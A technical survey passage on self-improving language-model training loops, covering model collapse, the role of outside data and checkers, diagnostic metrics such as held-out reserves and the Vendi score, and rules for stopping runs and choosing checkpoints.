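Accumulating data protects a model from collapse because the oldest data is real. In a question pool, the oldest questions are usually the worst because an untrained proposer wrote them. Keeping them preserves early variety but does not ground the model in real data.

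The outside data in Search Self-play consists of the list of known answers and the document collection, which are separate from the pool and remain when the program empties it. Most new questions start from an answer that the loop has rarely or never used. The run with resets therefore discarded only synthetic questions and kept receiving outside information, which research on model collapse would support.

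The solver also does not learn to write questions like those in the pool, so a topic that disappears from the pool can return. A topic that accounts for one question in 1,000 is missing from a ten-step window of 640 questions about half the time. Such a gap could eliminate the topic for good in a chain of generative models, but the proposer in a self-improving loop can write about it again at the next step, unless its own policy has narrowed.

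By the standards of collapse research, the growing pool did not fail either, since the model still improved.

The parallel with model collapse is strongest when a loop fine-tunes a model on its own stored answers, because the model then learns to reproduce its own output. Keeping only correct answers removes many errors but does not bring back rare solution methods that the sample missed. Real worked solutions, or at least answers from the original model, are therefore worth keeping in the training set.

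Majority-vote training is similar to the setups studied in model collapse research, because the solver's own answers become its training targets. Shafayat and colleagues kept it stable by using fixed labels that the model generated before training, which resembles keeping the original data.

The link between a narrow training set and memorisation probably also applies to solvers, because a solver can fit a small group of similar questions without learning a general method. But the evidence from images doesn't show how narrow a question pool can be before this happens. The π²/6 bound and the criterion for vanishing real data are only analogies here, because they assume a fixed distribution that each model is trained to estimate. A proposer has no fixed distribution to estimate and is supposed to change its questions as the solver improves.

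### What outside data can do in a self-improving loop

Outside data can supply a way to check answers, subject matter for new questions, or examples to start from. Bakshi and Chakraborty's theorem suggests that something should count as outside data only if it provides information about the right answer that the model's earlier training data did not. Running a program in Python provides such information, while asking the same model to vote again does not.

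The evidence is strongest for using a checker. Absolute Zero improved a coding model without outside questions because Python supplied the correct outputs, and Pu and colleagues' Python runs improved only when a gate ran each program. For image models, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) also lists a verifier and new real data as ways to prevent degradation. It notes that research had not yet found a way to prevent degradation completely in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

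Most real checkers make mistakes, though. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that the few earlier analyses of filtered data assumed a perfect verifier or errors with a very regular structure. A checker also can't add topics the proposer never covers. Pu and colleagues' loop nearly ran out of new tasks even though its gate worked well.

Documents can supply those topics, and often the answers too. The closest evidence that documents help comes from ordinary pre-training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that most of the benefits of synthetic text came from rephrasing real documents. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with mostly natural text. By analogy, a proposer should do better if each question starts from a different document, but the study covered a single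 round of pre-training, with no proposer or solver.

Evidence from the loops is less direct. Search Self-play did much worse without its document check, but that run still had its documents, so the result measures only their value for checking questions, not for suggesting them. Documents also don't guarantee correct answers. In Dr. Zero, the proposer and solver shared more errors over time even though every question came from a document.

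The case for seed tasks, a starting set of questions from outside the loop, is weaker. They show the proposer what a valid question looks like, and keeping some in every batch could help the solver retain skills that the proposer's questions no longer require. Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10 percent of the original text offers some support, but it concerns models trained to imitate text. Pu and colleagues started with 32 examples and still ran short of new tasks later. A direct test would run the same loop with no seeds, with a fixed set, and with a few new ones at every step, keeping the checker and the total number of questions the same.

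Where code can check the answers, a loop can therefore start without documents or a large seed set, and add documents later if the proposer's questions stop varying. A loop that teaches the model facts needs documents from the beginning. If neither a program nor a document can verify the answer, the safest addition is a steady supply of new questions with answers from outside the model. The Gaussian results suggest that adding only 1 percent would do little, but they don't show what share would be enough.

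It also matters which skills the outside data covers. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model's mathematical skills before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. Training could strengthen skills that were already good and weaken poor ones. A stronger model checked answers in every method the paper compared, so correct answers alone may not keep poor skills from getting worse. New outside questions are likely to help most with the solver's weakest skills, where its own questions and answers are least reliable.

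## Telling the failures apart during a run and deciding what to change

The in-loop reward is the easiest number to watch during a run, but it can rise for several reasons. The solver may have learned a general skill, memorised answers in the pool, or learned to repeat wrong reference answers. Or the questions may have become easier. In the Search Self-play run that penalised invalid questions, the solver's reward rose even as new questions ran out.

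*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the proposer's and solver's rewards over nine iterations of Absolute Zero's training method with a 3-billion-parameter model. On abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the proposer's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. We would expect both changes if the tasks became too easy, but also if the solver had learned abduction in general.

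### Measurements that separate the causes

To separate memorisation from skill, the program can randomly hold out, say, 5 percent of questions as they pass the gate and never train the solver on them. Because the selection is random, the held-out questions from any given step are on average as difficult as the training questions from that step.

The solver then attempts 200 questions from each group, five times each. The difference between the two pass rates typically has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance. At 64 valid questions per step, collecting a reserve of 200 takes about 60 steps. The program should leave near-copies of pool questions out of the reserve, because practice on a near-copy would hide memorisation.

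Without a reserve, researchers can compare pool questions with new ones that were equally hard for the starting model. This match is less exact, since a few attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's difficulty.

Comparing questions from the pool with reserved questions of the same age separates memorisation from staleness. If the solver does well on old pool questions but not on the reserved ones, it has memorised the pool questions. If it does well on both, the old questions have become too easy for it.

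The reserve comes from the same proposer as the pool, so testing on it can't show whether the solver has learned only the topics and phrasing that proposer uses most. Detecting this requires held-out tests from other sources, ideally one on the same kind of task as the loop and one on a different kind.

The remaining measurements are simpler:

- The valid-proposal rate is the number of questions that pass the gate divided by the number proposed.
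- The share of new questions is the number of batch slots with questions that the solver has never trained on, divided by all filled slots.
- The share of uniform groups needs separate counts for groups that are all correct and all wrong, because the first suggests easy questions and the second hard or faulty ones.
- For checked accuracy, a person, a program or a stronger model works out the right answers to about 200 random new questions. The program then compares the solver's true accuracy on them with the pass rate that the loop recorded.

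Measuring the diversity of questions takes more work. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. A program turns each of n questions into a vector and puts the similarity of every pair into a matrix K, in which each question has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Four identical questions score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. In their position paper on self-play, Yu and colleagues computed the score for sets of 1,000 generated prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 without example tasks to start from, while the best method of supplying examples scored 29.1. Scores are comparable only if the number of questions and the method of making vectors stay the same. A steady score doesn't guarantee useful questions. R-Zero's measures of wording and novelty stayed flat while most of its questions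 fell outside the rewarded range.

### Four invented runs

The figures in this table are invented. They show four runs at step 200, all of which had an in-loop reward of 0.50 at step 100. A question counts as old after 20 steps.

| Reading at step 200 | Healthy | Solver overfitting | Proposer stagnation | Corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop reward | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Valid proposals | 45% | 15% | 45% | 45% |
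| New questions in the batch | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate, new questions | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass rate, old questions from the pool | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass rate, old questions in reserve | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Uniform groups | 25% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Vendi score of new questions | 20 | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| Checked accuracy, new questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
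| Held-out accuracy since step 100, same kind of task | +4 points | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Held-out accuracy since step 100, other tasks | +2 points | −3 | 0 | −5 |

The healthy run has the lowest in-loop reward because its proposer keeps finding questions the solver sometimes fails. The share of uniform groups is high in all three failing runs, so it measures how much computation the loop wastes but doesn't identify the cause.

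It makes sense to check the labels first, because pass rates mean little if the reference answers are wrong. In the run with corrupted labels, the loop records a pass rate of 90 percent on new questions, but only 55 percent of the solver's answers are right. Testing on the reserve doesn't reveal this, because its reference answers come from the same source. The first change to try is a better check on answers, such as running code, or labels from an older version of the solver. The program should also relabel or delete the stored questions and, because the solver has already learned the errors, return to a checkpoint from before the pass rate rose above the solver's actual accuracy.

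The overfitting solver answers 98 percent of old pool questions correctly but only 62 percent of comparable reserved ones. Few proposals are valid, so old questions fill 80 percent of its batches. The first thing to try is a lower cap on how many times each question can return, even if this leaves some batch slots empty. A shorter retention window would not reduce the average number of repeats. If the accuracy gap stops growing, the next step is to find out why so few proposals pass the gate.

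In the run with a stagnating proposer, the labels are sound and practice on particular questions makes no difference. The solver really can answer almost everything the proposer writes, and the new questions amount to only about six different ones. Giving the proposer new documents or seed tasks would be a better first step than emptying the pool. If that fails, the next step would be to select and revise questions from a frozen model.

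A run can have two of these problems at once. One way to test a diagnosis is to copy the whole run at a checkpoint, change one setting in the copy, and train both versions for another 20 to 50 steps. If the diagnosis is right, the metric that prompted it should improve in the changed copy, whatever happens to the reward.

### Runs that improve and then decline

Researchers noticed early that rising accuracy can hide other losses. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers to existing questions for up to five iterations. Some runs fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, and others trained it to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. Accuracy usually rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five iterations. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 61.8 to 72.8 percent on grade-school mathematics.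 Meanwhile, the models' solutions became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Wu and colleagues call this pattern self-improvement reversal.

In later experiments, accuracy itself collapsed. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used REINFORCE to train 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems, with no proposer or pool, and rewarded code only if it passed every test. In one 200-step run, the 7B model's pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 steps and then fell to almost zero.

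A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the decline. Over three stages of 50 steps each, the run with a fixed penalty ended the stages at 7, 10 and 8 percent, and the run without a penalty ended them at 6, 75 and 22 percent. Lin thinks the policy narrows to habits that earn reward on the training problems and loses broader coding ability. Repetition of the problems may also have contributed, but the paper gives their number as 50 per stage in one place and about 70,000 in another, so readers can't tell how often the solver saw each one.

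The scores are also very noisy. According to the paper's appendix, each step's score comes from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem, so it depends heavily on which problem was chosen. Even if the model never changed, the highest of 20 scores would on average be nearly two standard deviations above the last one. Averages over several runs are better evidence. After ten successive stages of 20 steps, the 7B model trained with REINFORCE averaged 11.8 percent over five runs, down from 25.0 percent before training. With GRPO it averaged 20.7 percent, but the typical drop from a stage's peak to its end was about the same.

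Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, found a similar rise and decline in six existing self-training methods, each run for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. In the most basic loop, they had the model attempt 500 held-out mathematics problems eight times each:

| Round | Accuracy of one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
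|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This loop scored answers against known correct ones, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause of the decline. By the end, the model failed all eight attempts at many problems it could once solve, so it had lost abilities, not just consistency. The variety of solutions gave little advance warning because it didn't clearly fall until accuracy was falling too.

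### Measuring how much new information a round adds

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the decline from the training data. After each round, they fine-tune a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss per token is

ℓ(x) = −(1 / length of x) × Σ log M(xₖ | earlier tokens)

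where M is the small model fitted to round t − 1. The learnable information gain of round t is

Cₜ = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1

Suppose the average loss is 1.20 on the previous round's text and 1.26 on the new text. The gain is 0.06, so the new text is slightly less predictable. Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. If the first gain was 0.40, the threshold is 0.04, so training continues.

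If the small model matched the previous round's distribution perfectly, the gain would be

Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution pₜ from the old one, and H is the entropy of each round's text. A gain near zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that the data moved to new material while becoming less varied.

In all six methods, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also did so one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B and in a test on programming tasks. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of how varied the wording was fluctuated without giving a clear signal in the basic loop. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the gain fell below the threshold two rounds after the peak, unless the researchers refitted the small model on the first round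 of programming data.

So the measure predicted the end of improvement. However, all these runs eventually declined, so they cannot show how often the alarm would stop a run that would have kept improving. The gain also measures whether text is new, not whether it is correct or useful, so a solver that started to write nonsense would raise it.

A loop with a pool should calculate the gain from new questions only. Replayed questions make one round resemble the last, so they lower the gain even if the proposer is still writing varied questions. Keeping part of the previous round out of the small model's training and using that part as the baseline would also help. Otherwise the old text has an advantage because the small model was trained on it.

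*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different measure, epiplexity. To estimate it for a self-improving loop, Liu and colleagues train an observer model on the generated data and add up how much its loss on each token falls between first exposure and the end of training. Trivial and random text both score low, because the loss starts low on trivial text and stays high on random text. To limit memorisation, they take the score from the training epoch that best balances this total against the loss on held-out data.

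The solver's reward rose over the nine iterations, while this measure swung up and down. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that you can't tell from reward alone whether a loop is still producing useful data. But for induction tasks, five of the nine values were close to 76,000 bits and the other four were between 459,000 and 474,000. The estimate probably jumps when a different epoch comes out best, so the swings may have little to do with the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not yet widely validated and can't replace accuracy.

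When gains stop, adding questions from outside the loop can help. Wang and colleagues added new questions from public mathematics collections that resembled those the solver got wrong. The average score across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

### Stopping a run and choosing a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a final model from the six 15-round runs:

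| Rule | Average accuracy | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | 39.0 | 15.0 |
| Stop when the information gain stays low | 46.3 | 6.3 |
| Stop when held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds, and keep the best checkpoint | 47.0 | 7.7 |
| Pick the best test score in hindsight | 47.2 | 7.7 |

Either stopping rule recovers most of what the last checkpoint had lost. Information gain did no better than held-out accuracy in any of the six runs, so it is mainly useful when there are no questions with trusted answers to test on.

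Lin tested a rule that starts each stage from the previous stage's best checkpoint. Each stage runs for three steps more than the previous one took to peak, with a minimum of eight steps. With REINFORCE, the 7B model's final average was 22.2 percent over three runs, compared with 11.8 percent without the rule, and training used about 55 percent as much computation. The untrained model scored 25.0 percent, so the rule reduced the decline but did not produce a better model.

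Combined with GRPO, the rule improved two of three runs by about three points each. The third run peaked at 35 percent in its last stage and ended at zero. The rule sets the length of each stage in advance, so the stage could not end early when performance collapsed, and no later stage followed to restart from the better checkpoint. Rolling back to the peak checkpoint at the end would probably have saved the run.

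Rolling back to the best-scoring checkpoint is risky when scores are noisy, because a high score may reflect an easy problem more than a good model. Lin continued training for 20 steps from the step-50 peak of the long run and from a collapsed checkpoint at step 150. The first continuation ended at 81 percent and the second at 0, but they averaged 27 and 24 percent over the 20 steps. In another test, runs that always restarted from the best-scoring checkpoint ended at 0.4 percent on Python problems, while runs without rollback ended at 24.2 percent.

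A larger held-out set reduces the noise, but choosing among many checkpoints can still overfit that set. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50 percent and are tested on 500 questions. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 percentage points above the true accuracy on average. The real bias is usually smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same questions right. But it grows with every comparison, and a loop that rolls back repeatedly is in effect training on the held-out set.

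The choice of held-out set can matter even more than the noise. After five stages of REINFORCE, Lin's 7B models averaged 12.3 percent on one set of Python problems and 41.5 percent on another. An untrained 32B model scored 37.7 and 34.2 percent on the same sets. Results on the first set alone would suggest that training did serious damage, but the trained models beat the much larger model on the second.

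It is therefore safer to choose checkpoints with one set and report the result on another that plays no part in any decision. The selection set should cover more than one kind of task, and some of its questions should be replaced from time to time during a long run.

For example, a loop could test the solver on the same 500 selection questions every ten steps. If one question in five changes between right and wrong from one checkpoint to another, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A reasonable rule would be to stop when two tests in a row are at least 4 points below the best score so far. Averaging neighbouring tests before choosing the best checkpoint would make it less likely that a checkpoint is chosen because of one lucky score.

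A rollback should restore the proposer and the pool as well as the solver. Otherwise the restored solver may face questions that are too hard for it, and any wrong labels that entered the pool after the checkpoint will still be there. The restarted run will probably decline again unless the cause of the decline is also fixed.
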